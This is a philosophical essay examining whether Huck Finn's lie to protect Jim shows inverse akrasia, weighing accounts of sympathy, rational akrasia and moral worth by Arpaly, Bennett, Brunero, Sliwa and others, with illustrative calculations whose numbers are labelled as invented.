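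*Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* reverses Arpaly's order of explanation. Taylor argues that Huck's response in helping Jim determines his sense of Jim's humanity. Taylor's account fits the beginning of the story well, because Huck already treats his promise to Jim as binding when they are on the island, before they have spent any time on the raft. Arpaly needs Huck to perceive Jim's humanity first, because on her view that perception makes his reluctance a response to a moral reason.

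### From shared distress to injustice

Kleist (2009), in *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic*, thinks that Huck's feeling develops into a sense of justice. Kleist begins with empathy, or feeling something with another person, which is one kind of sympathy in Bennett's broad sense. Following the philosopher Nancy Snow, he says that for Huck to empathize with Jim, Jim must feel an emotion, Huck must feel it because Jim does, and Huck must understand that Jim feels it.

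Kleist then uses the work of the psychologist Martin Hoffman to explain how empathy can change. At first Huck shares Jim's distress at having to flee. Then he notices that Jim is a good man who has done nothing wrong, and that the law punishes him anyway. Hoffman would call this a lack of reciprocity, which includes people getting what they deserve. Noticing it turns Huck's distress into an empathic feeling of injustice. Huck recognizes the injustice through feeling and could not explain it. But Kleist thinks he must already have some principle of justice, and suggests that people taught him early on to respect others and praise good character.

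Kleist supports this with a real case that Hoffman takes from R. Coles. A white fourteen-year-old in the South had spent weeks harassing a Black boy at his school. One day he began to see the boy as a kid rather than a target, and he defended him against the others and apologized. When Coles asked why, he said that the Black boy had always behaved, whatever people did to him, and that something in himself had begun to change. The first part of this answer is close to what Hoffman means by a lack of reciprocity. The white boy gave this explanation after the event, but it suggests that someone can begin to respond to unfairness before he has a principle to explain his response.

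Huck fits the account less well. He and Jim both tremble as they approach the free states, but Jim trembles with excitement, and Huck trembles because he has realized that he is to blame for helping Jim escape. Kleist takes "I can't get out of it" to refer to Huck's compassion for Jim, but Huck is talking about his decision to turn Jim in. The plainest injustice in the chapter is that another man owns Jim's children, and Huck sides with the owner. Kleist also cites no passage in which anyone teaches Huck to judge people by their character. Huck may well share some of Jim's distress, but there is little sign that it has become a feeling of injustice by the time he lies.

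### Which change would have removed his reluctance

If a feeling is a response to some fact, it should depend on that fact. Holton treats this as a minimum requirement for acting for moral reasons: if the reasons had been different, Huck would have acted differently. We can therefore test each account by asking which change in the situation would have removed his reluctance.

The novel gives little support to the idea that Huck's sympathy is a response to Jim's childlike features. If it were, Huck would have turned in a stern and self-possessed Jim who had been just as kind to him. Jim is most childlike when he is trusting and easily fooled, and those qualities tempt Huck to play tricks on him. In the canoe, Huck weakens when he hears Jim call from fifty yards away to thank him for keeping a promise.

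Huck's friendship with Jim explains his sympathy better than Jim's personhood does. The men in the skiff are looking for five other runaways, who are just as much persons as Jim, and Huck shows no concern for them. This is weak evidence, because he could not have helped them anyway. Clarke offers stronger evidence that Huck expresses no sympathy for Jim's wife and children, though people who feel sympathy for a man usually feel some for his family too. Clarke adds that Huck shows no particular concern for any of the dozen or so other slaves he meets after the lie.

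This last claim is too strong. Clarke himself mentions Huck's disapproval of a sale that splits up a family, and in that scene Huck says he could hardly bear to watch them crying. The family members were not his friends, but he saw their grief, whereas he has not seen Jim's children suffer.

Making Jim a stranger therefore removes both the friendship and everything Huck learned about Jim by living with him. To separate the two, suppose they travelled together as in the novel but have since quarrelled, and Jim wants nothing more to do with Huck. If Huck would then turn Jim in, his reluctance was loyalty to a friend; if he still could not do it, he was responding to something about Jim that a quarrel would not change. The novel contains no such quarrel, but Huck's sympathy does not always depend on friendship, since he pities the two swindlers when a crowd has tarred and feathered them, even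 though one of them sold Jim.

Personhood is harder to test, because so much else would change with it. If Huck had travelled with a dog that kept watch for him and was overjoyed when he came back, he would probably have been reluctant to give it up too. So some of his reluctance to give up Jim may not depend on Jim being a person. But Huck also responds to things that only a person can do, such as reminding him of a promise or telling him that he has behaved like trash.

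This is still less than Arpaly claims. As Clarke explains, Arpaly attributes two discoveries to Huck. One is that Jim has full moral status, meaning he matters as much as any white person. The other is that people have this status because they are human, not because they are white. Someone can feel bound by a promise to Jim without making either discovery.

Clarke suggests that Huck has unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get. Suppose the slave hunters would have taken Jim back to Miss Watson, to live near his family, and she would not have sold him. Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in should then have disappeared on Clarke's account but remained on Arpaly's.

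Huck considers something close to this possibility before he writes his letter, when he thinks that if Jim has to be a slave, he would be far better off at home with his family. He drops the idea because Miss Watson might sell Jim down the river anyway, and because everyone would despise Jim for his ingratitude and make him feel it. This supports Clarke, since Huck does not object to slavery near home in itself. But he also minds how people would make Jim feel, a concern that goes beyond hard work and separation from family.

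The test is limited because friendship and Jim's personhood might each have been enough to stop Huck. Removing either one would then have left him reluctant, even though both were affecting him. The novel still makes the childlike features an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that Huck's sympathy depends heavily on close contact with the people he feels it for.

### Feeling as a way of seeing

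Sympathy's dependence on contact suggests a comparison with sight. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that emotions are perceptions of value. On this view, being afraid of a dog is experiencing it as dangerous, much as looking at a tomato involves experiencing it as red. Emotions, like visual experiences, can persist when a person believes otherwise. Someone who knows that flying is safe may still be frightened on a plane. If Huck's sick feeling is a perception of this kind, he experiences betraying Jim as bad even though he believes it is his duty.

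Döring also defends the feeling in *Huckleberry Finn – Pionier einer neuen Wertwahrnehmung* ("pioneer of a new perception of value"). She distinguishes three things that philosophers might mean by calling an emotion rational, and argues that Huck's sympathy is rational in the sense that it fits an objective feature of his situation. Whether it is rational for him to act on it is a further question. Unlike Bennett's contrast between reasons and pulls, her view accounts for how a feeling can be correct or mistaken.

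In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady objects that emotions need reasons, whereas perceptions do not. Nobody has to justify seeing a tomato as red. But if someone is afraid of a dog, it makes sense to ask why, and the person should be able to point to something like its teeth or its growl. Those are the evidence that the dog is dangerous, and the fear adds none. Brady thinks emotions help instead by keeping people's attention on what may be important and making them look for reasons.

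Brady's objection fits Huck well. If someone asked Huck why he felt sick, the best answer would mention Jim's trust and the promise, which he knows about without any help from his feelings. Under his town's code he should ignore these facts, but his sympathy keeps him from doing so. In the later scene with the letter, he cannot stop thinking about the trip down the river. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* suggests how such facts might matter to him. On this view, Huck can appreciate a consideration as a moral reason through the way it feels to him, without explicitly believing that it is one.

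Holton connects feeling and belief more closely than this. He thinks that sympathy normally forces moral beliefs on people, as sight forces beliefs about the world. He contrasts Huck with patients who have blindsight. On one account, they do see, but so poorly that they don't trust what they see. Huck's sympathy and his upbringing, however, both affect him strongly and push him towards opposite conclusions. If Holton is right, Huck's sympathy would at least put him under pressure to believe that he should not betray Jim.

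### How trust can grow while a belief stays fixed

The comparison with sight does not explain how Huck came to feel as he did. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) discusses research that traces moral intuitions to fast, automatic, "button-pushing" emotional responses. He contrasts it with a growing body of neuroscience that treats the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings, as a flexible learning system. If the neuroscience is right, Huck's sympathy could be the result of what he had learned about Jim, even if Bennett is correct that Huck never reasoned his way to it.

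A simple rule illustrates how this might work. It is not Railton's model, and the numbers are invented:

new value = old value + rate × surprise

Let the value be how much Huck trusts Jim, from 0 to 1, and let the surprise be how much better or worse Jim behaves than Huck expected. Suppose that Huck's trust starts at 0.20, the rate is 0.3, and each kindness from Jim counts as 1. The first kindness is a surprise of 0.80, so Huck's trust rises by 0.24 to 0.44. Three more raise it to 0.61, 0.73 and 0.81. The increases get smaller because Huck comes to expect kindness from Jim.

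The same rule can leave Huck's belief about slavery unchanged. Suppose his confidence that people ought to return runaway slaves is 1, and he revises this belief only in response to what people say about slavery. Everyone he listens to agrees with it, so the surprise is zero and his confidence stays at 1. Jim's kindness doesn't change the belief, because Huck doesn't see that kindness as evidence about whether one person may own another.

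A learned feeling of this kind would also differ from a fixed reflex. If Jim betrayed Huck once, Huck's trust in him would fall from 0.81 to 0.57, whereas a reflexive response to big eyes would stay the same. Huck's trust in an enslaved person he had never met would still be 0.20, unless he generalised from Jim. This would help explain why he cares so much about Jim and so little about Jim's children.

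A feeling that comes from learning can still be a poor guide. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning mechanisms, but argues that philosophers who appeal to them still have to give reasons for trusting them. For example, if Huck learns only from how well Jim treats him, he is learning that Jim is good to have around, and he could learn the same about a slaveholder who was kind to him.

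To learn that Jim is a person like himself, Huck would have to be surprised by something that didn't benefit him. This happens later in the journey, when he hears Jim mourning for his wife and children. Huck concludes that Jim cares as much for his people as white people do for theirs, and adds that it "don't seem natural." But this is seven chapters after he lies to the slave hunters. Arpaly may be right about how Huck comes to see Jim as a person, but wrong to think that he already did when he told the lie.

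## Whether acting against one's own judgment can be rational

Huck's reluctance may have been a response to a real reason not to betray Jim, but acting on it could still have been irrational. If Bennett and Arpaly are right about what Huck believed, he did what he thought he ought not to do. Most philosophers consider that irrational, whether or not the belief is true.

### Davidson's principle of continence

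The modern version of this view comes from Donald Davidson's 1970 paper *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* Davidson wanted to explain how akrasia can happen at all. If someone really judges one action better than another and is free to do either, we would expect him to do the one he judges better.

As Tenenbaum explains in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Davidson's solution is to distinguish two judgments. One is the conditional, all-things-considered judgment that A is better than B in light of all the relevant considerations. The other is the unconditional, or "all-out", judgment that B is better than A. Someone who acts akratically makes both judgments and does B. The two don't contradict each other, because only one is conditional. So Huck could judge that telling is better given everything he knows about Miss Watson, the law and his promise, and still make the all-out judgment that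 not telling is better. Davidson thinks this is possible but always irrational, because it violates what he calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

Acting against one's own judgment is incoherent whether or not the judgment is correct. *Rational Akrasia* (Brunero, 2013) gives the example of someone who believes he ought to take the day off but doesn't intend to. His attitudes clash even if he really ought to be at the office. On this view, Huck was also incoherent, although he was lucky not to act on his false belief that he ought to turn Jim in.

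### Judgments that leave reasons out

In 1990 Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre each argued that akrasia is sometimes rational. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Irrationality*, quotes Audi's main example in full. John is a retributivist, meaning he believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment. His daughter has spent hours on the phone when she should have been studying, and he judges that he ought to keep her in on Saturday. When he goes to tell her, he looks into her eyes, realizes how upset she will be, and lets her go with a stern rebuke. He still thinks he ought to have kept her in, and he feels guilty afterwards. But he also believes he must be a reasonable parent, and he knows the punishment would hurt her and make her rebel. If he had thought about it longer, he might have changed his mind.

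Audi argues that John's leniency is rational because it fits his beliefs and desires as a whole better than the punishment would. John's judgment was based on only some of them. McIntyre's argument, as Brunero presents it, relies on what Bernard Williams called internal reasons, reasons a person could come to act on by reasoning from his own desires, values and commitments. Someone can have an internal reason without knowing it, perhaps because of a false belief. If he then acts against his judgment, he may be doing what his own values support.

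Arpaly developed the case further in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) and in *Unprincipled Virtue*. One of her everyday examples is Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry. As Harman (2007) describes the example in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, Emily has gradually noticed ways in which chemistry doesn't suit her, but she has never put them into words. She leaves them out when she considers whether to stay, so she concludes that she should. She quits anyway, thinking she is probably being weak-willed and making a mistake. Later she realizes that she left because of what she had noticed.

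Emily's judgment rests on only part of what she knows, whereas her wish to leave reflects the rest. Arpaly therefore thinks Emily is more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying. Arpaly compares such cases with what she calls dawning, in which someone changes their mind after long exposure to new evidence without deliberating. People usually accept that a belief formed this way can be rational, and Arpaly sees no reason to treat actions differently.

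Arpaly grants that it would be absurd to recommend that people act against their best judgment, but she distinguishes a theory of rationality from a manual for deliberation. A manual gives advice that people can follow while deciding what to do. Nobody can follow the advice to act against their best judgment, because anyone who concluded that they should do so would have changed their judgment. A theory of rationality assesses what people do, and its assessments can be true even if they would be useless as advice. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post defending Arpaly that shares its title with Brunero's article, compares this with telling someone not to think of an elephant. The person cannot follow the instruction by concentrating on it, though she may well go all day without thinking of one.

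A reader of the post objects that a person's judgment is her best guess about what to do. If she thinks one option has a 90% chance of winning and another has a 10% chance, it is rational to choose the first, even if it then loses. The author replies that this example involves a mistake about a fact, whereas Arpaly is concerned with people who misjudge what their own beliefs and desires support. Emily already has the relevant information about chemistry but has failed to take it into account.

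It is less clear that Huck has made this kind of mistake. Every adult he trusts has told him that returning a runaway is a duty, and he isn't obviously reasoning badly if he takes their word for it. Emily only has to remember what she dislikes about chemistry, while Huck would have to see for himself that Jim's kindness bears on whether he should return Jim.

Audi's appeal to overall fit can also favor prejudiced actions. Arpaly describes a liberal who crosses the road to avoid people of another race. If his prejudice runs through more of his beliefs and desires than his liberal opinions do, crossing fits his mind as a whole better than walking past them. So Huck's lie could fit his character well even if he isn't responding to anything that makes it right. Arpaly needs the further claim that Huck's feeling reflects good reasons.

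### Tracking reasons and monitoring oneself

Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, starts by observing that emotions sometimes alert people to real and important reasons they can't articulate, even when they judge that there are no such reasons and everything else they believe justifies that judgment. Suppose a woman has checked her business partner's accounts and found nothing wrong, but still feels uneasy about him. If she is uneasy because he has started to answer simple questions slightly too quickly, she is tracking a reason for caution, though she doesn't represent it to herself as a reason and may not know she has noticed it.

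In her review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue*, Driver similarly says that Huck responds to the right sort of moral reasons, although he cannot represent them correctly as moral reasons.

Jones thinks a rational agent must not only track reasons but also monitor her own responses, so that she knows when to trust a feeling and when to override it. The uneasy woman should ask whether her suspicions of people have usually been right, and whether she has some other motive for distrusting this man. If she has envied him for years, she has less reason to trust her unease.

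Harman suggests some cautions of this kind on Arpaly's behalf. Someone who knows she is unhealthily power-hungry should be suspicious of any inclination to become head of her department. Putting one's reasons into words is also more useful when a question is complicated or remote from one's life, such as how to vote. Harman still thinks that people who tend to over-analyse should take their instincts more seriously, and should not assume an action is irrational just because they cannot say why they are inclined to do it.

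Huck hardly monitors his sympathy. He puts his silence down to weakness and never asks whether the feeling has been a good guide before. When he decides to do whatever comes handiest, he stops trying to work out which of his promptings to trust. Jones's view would support calling someone rational if she lied for Jim because she had learned to take such feelings seriously. At most, it shows that Huck has one of the two abilities a rational agent needs.

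### Still incoherent

Brunero replies that none of these arguments shows that akrasia is rational. He understands rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, so he sets aside the observation that akratic people can act for good reasons, including Jones's point about emotions. If someone believes he ought to stay at home but intends to go to the office, a good reason to go does not make his intention fit any better with his belief.

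Audi's argument is harder for Brunero to dismiss because it is itself about coherence. Brunero grants that John is more rational in letting his daughter go than he would be in punishing her. But one option can be more rational than another even when both are irrational, just as one can be better than another when both are bad. Brunero points out that Arpaly claims only this, since she says "more rational" and not "rational".

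Audi goes further and claims that John's leniency is rational on balance, because it makes his attitudes cohere overall despite one local clash. Brunero answers that John could have avoided the clash by giving up his belief that he ought to punish her and then letting her go. He compares John to a driver on a railway line with a train coming, who could go forward safely but instead reverses over someone's dog. Saying that avoiding the train mattered more than the dog would be a poor defence, because the driver could have avoided the train without hitting the dog.

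This reply depends on John being able to give up his belief, but Brunero also describes a man, Jack, who cannot. Like John, Jack believes that he ought to punish his daughter. He recognizes that he has insufficient evidence for this, but he knows that reviewing the arguments will not change his mind, at least before Saturday. Brunero thinks Jack's akrasia is rational, although Jack is not fully rational, because he holds a belief that he considers unsupported.

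Huck resembles Jack in that he probably could not have given up his belief about runaways before the skiff reached him. But he considers the belief obviously true, not unsupported, and thinks he is too weak to live up to it. So Brunero's exception does not cover him, and on Brunero's view he is irrational, though perhaps less so than if he had told.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, also holds that akrasia is always incoherent, but he gives feelings a larger part in curing it. He compares two ways of stating what rationality requires:

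- Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow reading, Huck's judgment commits him to telling, however bad the judgment is. On the wide reading, rationality rules out only the combination of judging that he ought to tell and not intending to. Huck can avoid this combination by forming the intention or by dropping the judgment. Hinchman argues that dropping the judgment can be reasoning and not just a lapse. When someone finds that he cannot commit himself to what he has judged best, his reluctance may be a reason to mistrust the judgment. Hinchman calls this reasoning "upstream" because people normally reason from a judgment to an intention. He thinks defenders of rational akrasia have really noticed how reasonable such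 self-mistrust can be.

Harman reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler case. Suppose all the reasons you can state favour one job, but you have a strong gut feeling in favour of another. If you decide to trust the feeling, you now judge that you should take the other job, so you aren't akratic when you take it. Similarly, if Huck had taken his sick feeling as a sign that he was wrong about his duty, he could have lied for Jim without incoherence. But in the novel, he lies and still thinks he has done wrong.

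Joshi (2017) agrees that akratic people are always irrational, but he thinks that inverse akratics like Huck have the right intention and the wrong belief, so their failure is theoretical and not practical. He argues that a person's total evidence determines both what it is rational for her to believe and what it is rational for her to intend. If she believes that she ought to do one thing and intends another, at least one of these attitudes must therefore be a mistake. Joshi's view is an attractive description of Huck, but it faces the same difficulty about his evidence. If what his neighbours told him made it rational for him to believe that he ought to tell, Joshi would have to say that he should also have intended to tell.

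Two other writers doubt that the disputed cases are akratic. Sullivan-Bissett suspects that Arpaly has changed the subject. She thinks akrasia is puzzling because someone decides to do one thing while recognizing that another would be better. An action done without deliberation may be inconsistent with the person's judgment without being a decision against it. Emily and Huck know they are acting against their judgment, so this worry is less serious for them than for someone who acts absent-mindedly.

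Tenenbaum asks why we should say that Huck kept his judgment if he chose the right action for the right reasons. He thinks that, other things being equal, we should not attribute needless irrationality to people. He contrasts Huck with a divorce lawyer who tells a client's secret at a party. The lawyer had good grounds for keeping the secret, had resisted the temptation many times, and immediately regretted telling it. It would be strange to suppose that he changed his mind for one minute and then changed it back. But Huck's belief also seems the same before and after the lie. The main difference is that Huck's belief was false, but people can hold false beliefs as steadily as true ones.

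### How much a feeling should count

Hinchman and Harman both allow that a feeling can be a reason to revise a judgment. How far someone should revise it depends on how often the feeling arises when it should and how often it arises when it shouldn't. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that Huck is 90% sure that betraying Jim is right, which leaves a 10% chance that it is wrong. Suppose also that he feels strong reluctance in 80% of cases where an act is wrong, and in 10% of cases where it is right. Now imagine 1,000 occasions on which he starts out equally sure. In 100 of them the act is wrong, and he feels reluctance in 80. In the other 900 the act is right, and he feels reluctance in 90. So he feels reluctance 170 times in all, and the act is wrong in 80 of them:

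probability of wrong, given reluctance = 80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

One episode of reluctance should therefore raise the probability that betrayal is wrong from 10% to about 47%. Huck should expect a second, independent episode in 64 of the 80 cases where betrayal is wrong, but in only 9 of the 90 where it is right. If one occurs, the probability rises to 64 out of 73, or about 88%.

After one episode, Huck should still think that betrayal is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But if he also thinks that wrongly sending a man into slavery is even a little worse than wrongly depriving an owner of him, he should already refuse. His refusal would then follow his judgment that he ought not to take the risk, so the example is not a case of rational akrasia. It shows how someone who treated his reluctance as evidence could come to a different judgment, and how overconfident he would be if he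 ignored it.

The result depends heavily on how often Huck feels strong reluctance when an act is right. If he feels it in 60% of those 900 cases, that adds 540 false alarms to the 80 cases where he feels it and the act is wrong. One episode then raises the probability that the act is wrong from 10% to only about 13%, or 80 out of 620. He would need eight independent episodes to raise it above 50%.

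For Huck, 60% may be closer to the truth than 10%. Betraying Jim would hurt someone he is fond of, and people are reluctant to do that even when they should. For example, the mother in Bennett's example is reluctant to hand her screaming child to the doctor. Huck's false alarms may be rare across everything he does, since most right acts don't upset anyone, but a feeling that arises nearly every time one has to hurt a friend provides little evidence about whether one should.

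The second episode is as strong evidence as the first only if the two are independent. Huck's affection for Jim may explain both why he feels sick in the canoe and why, much later, he cannot go through with the letter. If someone who was reluctant the first time was bound to be reluctant again, whether or not the act was wrong, the second episode would add no evidence, and the probability that the act is wrong would stay at 47%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that, after a first episode, the chance of a second is 90% if the act is wrong and 60% if it is right. The probability then rises to about 57%, compared with 88% if the episodes are independent.

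Huck also has to start with some doubt. If he is 99% sure that betrayal is right, two independent episodes at the original rates raise the probability that it is wrong to only 39%. If he is completely certain, no amount of reluctance will change that probability. After the lie, he says he knew very well he had done wrong, which sounds closer to certainty than to 90%.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that Huck knows his error rates. To work them out, he would need a record of acts he knew to be right or wrong without relying on the feeling he was testing. His only standard for judging those acts is the code he learned in Missouri. By that code, every pang he felt about returning a runaway would count as a false alarm, so his sympathy would seem less reliable to him the more often it was right about slavery.

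## Whether Huck deserves credit for saving Jim

Huck may have been irrational to lie for Jim and still deserve credit for it. The arguments about akrasia concern how well his attitudes fit together, whereas credit seems to depend on why he acted. Suppose a man believes he must never spend money on strangers, but buys a child dinner because she is hungry. Most people would still think well of him even though he acted against his own belief, and Arpaly's theory of moral worth explains why.

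### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly develops her theory from Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He seems to do the right thing by accident, and she asks what makes it an accident. He would deserve no credit even if the pursuit of profit always led to honest dealing, so the unreliability of greed can't be the whole explanation. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel, even though the scandal has nothing to do with what makes it good.

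Her account of praise has two clauses:

- Right reasons: a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if and only if she does it for the reasons that make it right.
- Concern: other things being equal, she deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern that led her to act.

By moral concern Arpaly means concern for what actually matters morally, which may differ from what the person thinks matters.

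The right reasons clause conflicts with Barbara Herman's view, developed from Kant, that a right act has moral worth only if the person did it out of an interest in doing right. Arpaly argues that such an interest is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He badly wants to kill Tamara and spares her only because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do the right thing, and he is correct that sparing Tamara is right. But he deserves no praise, because her ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

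Arpaly argues that people can deserve credit for doing right without being interested in doing right. She describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. If people earned credit only by acting on their principles, he would be a bad person who happened to do good. She thinks most of us would call him a good person who is bad at abstract thinking. He helps because his classmates need it, and their need is what makes helping right. On her reading, Huck is like the student in that he is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person.

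Julia Markovits defended a similar thesis in 2010. On her account, an act has moral worth if and only if the person's reasons for doing it (his motivating reasons) coincide with the reasons that make it right (the justifying reasons). Ron's motivating reason is Tamara's ethnicity, which does not justify sparing her. If Huck lies to keep Jim from going back to slavery, his motivating reason does justify the lie. For both Markovits and Arpaly, whether Huck deserves credit does not depend on what he thinks about the morality of his act.

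### How deeply Huck cares

The concern clause makes credit a matter of degree. Arpaly treats concern as a kind of desire and suggests three imperfect signs of how much a person cares about something: how much it affects the person's emotions, how readily they notice things that bear on it, and how much it takes to stop them from acting on that concern. She does not measure concern by what people endorse, since a woman may care deeply about a man she thinks she should not care about. She also does not measure it by how intensely people feel at the moment, since a thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda more strongly than her concern for her friends, even though she cares more about her friends.

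She illustrates this with three people who give to charity. One keeps giving even when severely depressed. Another gives as long as nothing is troubling her. A third gives on a whim one Sunday morning because a charity has phoned and her credit card is close to the bed. All three may act for the same good reason, but the first deserves the most praise and the third deserves very little.

Arpaly makes the same point about inverse akrasia by comparing Huck with Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. She says that Goebbels's diaries and speeches record frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness of will. He blamed them on fatigue and stress and overcame them fairly easily. Arpaly imagines that at the end of a long day he fails to overcome his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, at little risk to himself. Even if he acts for the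 same reasons as Huck, he deserves hardly any praise. He is deeply racist, his compassion is shallow, and he would not have acted on it if he had been less tired.

Arpaly does not quote the diaries, and Bennett's mistake about Himmler is a reason to want quotations. But her comparison does not depend on them, because the occasion she describes is imaginary and an invented official would work just as well.

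Huck does not need to be tired or drunk to help Jim. Arpaly thinks his concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome his convictions, which shows how shallow his racism is. She recognizes that he might instead have very little self-control, but assumes he doesn't. The novel gives her some support, because Huck fakes his own murder and talks two armed men out of searching the raft, so he can evidently carry out a plan under pressure. Still, his concern only narrowly wins. He paddles away from the raft intending to betray Jim, and he later writes the letter to Miss Watson. Someone who cared more would never have set out. But Huck's concern had to overcome nearly everything he had been taught, and most people's concern is never tested that much.

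It also doesn't matter that Huck has not known Jim for long. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. He deserves credit for this record only because it is a sign of devotion to his students. He would deserve little credit if he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. A teacher who became deeply devoted to his students a few months ago could deserve as much credit as Steve.

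Arpaly and Schroeder had explained such differences in 1999 with their "whole self" view. They opposed philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt, who identified a person's real self with the motives that person endorses on reflection. On Frankfurt's approach, Huck's sympathy looks like an outside force that overpowers him. Arpaly and Schroeder treat Huck's beliefs and feelings as equally his own, and think he deserves more credit the better his motive fits with the rest of his mind. Goebbels's compassion conflicts with most of what he believes and wants. Huck's concern for Jim fits with his promise on the island and his apology after the fog, but it conflicts with his belief that Jim is property, which on this view should reduce his credit somewhat.

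### Responding to only some of the reasons

An act is usually right because of several facts about it, and Harman asks how many of them a person must respond to in order to deserve praise. Suppose Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want and gives it to Annabelle to make her happy. Olivia deserves praise. But her act is right partly because it leaves nobody worse off and breaks no promise, and she probably isn't responding to every such fact. Nobody would deserve praise if it required responding to every fact that makes an act right.

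Responding to one central right-making feature, such as Annabelle's happiness, may not be enough to deserve praise. In one example, Trudy gives Annabelle a cookie for the same reason as Olivia, but she is obsessed with Annabelle and would hurt other people to make her happy. Harman thinks Trudy deserves no praise at all. The reply Harman finds most attractive on Arpaly's behalf is that Olivia also responds to the absence of any reason not to give the cookie away, whereas Trudy does not care whether there is such a reason.

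This reply does not show that Huck deserves credit. Harman points out that there are some reasons to turn Jim in, such as the law, and that the full explanation of why Huck should not do so is that the harm of slavery outweighs them. Huck is hardly responding to that whole explanation. Harman still thinks he could deserve praise, so she takes his case to be a problem for the theory.

Unlike Trudy, Huck worries about what he is doing to Miss Watson, and feels mean about it. His guilt results from a false moral belief, since he overestimates her claim on Jim. But the guilt is still some evidence that he is not merely obsessed with Jim, because it shows that he cares about how his actions affect other people too.

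### Whether he does right by accident

Zoë Johnson King argues that if Huck has no idea that he is doing right, he does right by accident, and nobody deserves credit for that. Her principle is that someone who has no idea she is performing an act of a certain type performs an act of that type accidentally. For example, a woman at a party who makes fun of a politician without knowing that his sister is listening insults the sister's family by accident.

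Holton rejects the principle because cyclists steer correctly without knowing how they do it. Their success is no accident, since they have learned to steer and do so reliably when they need to.

Huck notices what he is doing, so a closer comparison is a speaker who notices her own grammar. Suppose a teacher has convinced a girl that "if I were you" is bad English. She still says it whenever she is not paying attention, and then scolds herself. It is no accident that she speaks correctly, because she grew up among people who speak that way.

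These examples count against Johnson King's principle, but they don't show that Huck deserves credit. The cyclist and the girl reliably get things right, but Arpaly denies that reliability is enough for moral worth. If honesty were always profitable, Kant's grocer would reliably charge fair prices and still deserve no praise. So Arpaly has to rely on the connection between Huck's motive and what makes his act right.

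If that connection holds, Huck's ignorance is limited. He knows that he is protecting Jim, and from what, but he doesn't know that this makes the lie right. A man who pulls a stranger out of a river and later learns that the stranger is a duke has saved a duke by accident, because the title had nothing to do with why he jumped in. But keeping Jim out of slavery is both what Huck is trying to do and what makes his act right. That makes it hard to see his acting rightly as a coincidence, though Johnson King could still insist that Huck deserves credit only if he sees the connection himself.

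### Whether he has to know or believe it

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth if and only if the person does it out of concern for doing what is right and knows that the act is right. She calls this the Rightness Condition.

Ron is not a counterexample to Sliwa's condition, because his belief that he should spare Tamara rests on a false theory about whom one may kill and so is hardly knowledge. Sliwa and Arpaly can therefore agree that he deserves no praise. They are more likely to disagree about someone who relies on advice. Suppose a nurse asks a wise colleague whether to report a doctor, and the colleague says yes without explaining why. If the nurse now knows that she should report him, and does so because it is right, she meets Sliwa's condition. Arpaly can give her less credit, because she is not moved by the harm the doctor is doing.

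Arpaly and Sliwa also disagree about whether Huck deserves credit if he has no idea that he is doing right. Sliwa gives credit only to people who know they are doing right, and knowing something normally requires believing it, so Huck would get no credit for the lie that saves Jim. Arpaly observes that many philosophers and psychologists think people can know things without knowing that they know them. If Huck had this sort of knowledge, he might meet Sliwa's condition, but Arpaly would then have to give up her claim that he has no belief that he is doing right.

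Arpaly agrees that Huck would be a better person if he had better moral beliefs. People who mistake their virtues for vices are likely to try to get rid of them. Some right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are also very hard for people who cannot think well about moral questions. She thinks these are reasons to regret Huck's ignorance, but not to deny him credit for what he does in spite of it.

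James Montmarquet disagrees in *Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology* (2012). He argues that Huck may be blameless for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, and therefore for not acting on it, but that this only makes him "blamelessly unpraiseworthy." Montmarquet is right that excusing someone is different from praising him, and readers who sympathize with Huck's ignorance could easily confuse the two. But Arpaly praises Huck for what moved him, not for being blameless, so Montmarquet also has to show that this motive is not enough for praise without the belief.

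In *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, Craig Taylor replies to Montmarquet that many of our everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on moral beliefs about them. This seems right. Someone who puts an arm around a crying stranger need not first think she ought to, and she still deserves credit. But she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong, while Huck, according to Bennett and Arpaly, thinks he is. So one could accept that people can deserve credit for acts that don't rest on a moral belief, and still deny that they can deserve it for acts that go against one.

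*Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis*, a student-journal paper, offers another answer to Montmarquet. It argues that Huck does act from duty, and traces his actions to an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity. But Kant requires people to act "without any inclination, simply from duty," and it is hard to explain Huck's lie without mentioning how he feels about Jim. A commitment to humanity should also extend to Jim's children, though Huck takes their owner's side. And if someone can act from duty while sincerely believing that he is neglecting it, Kantians and Arpaly may disagree about little more than what to call his motive.

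### If Huck had turned Jim in

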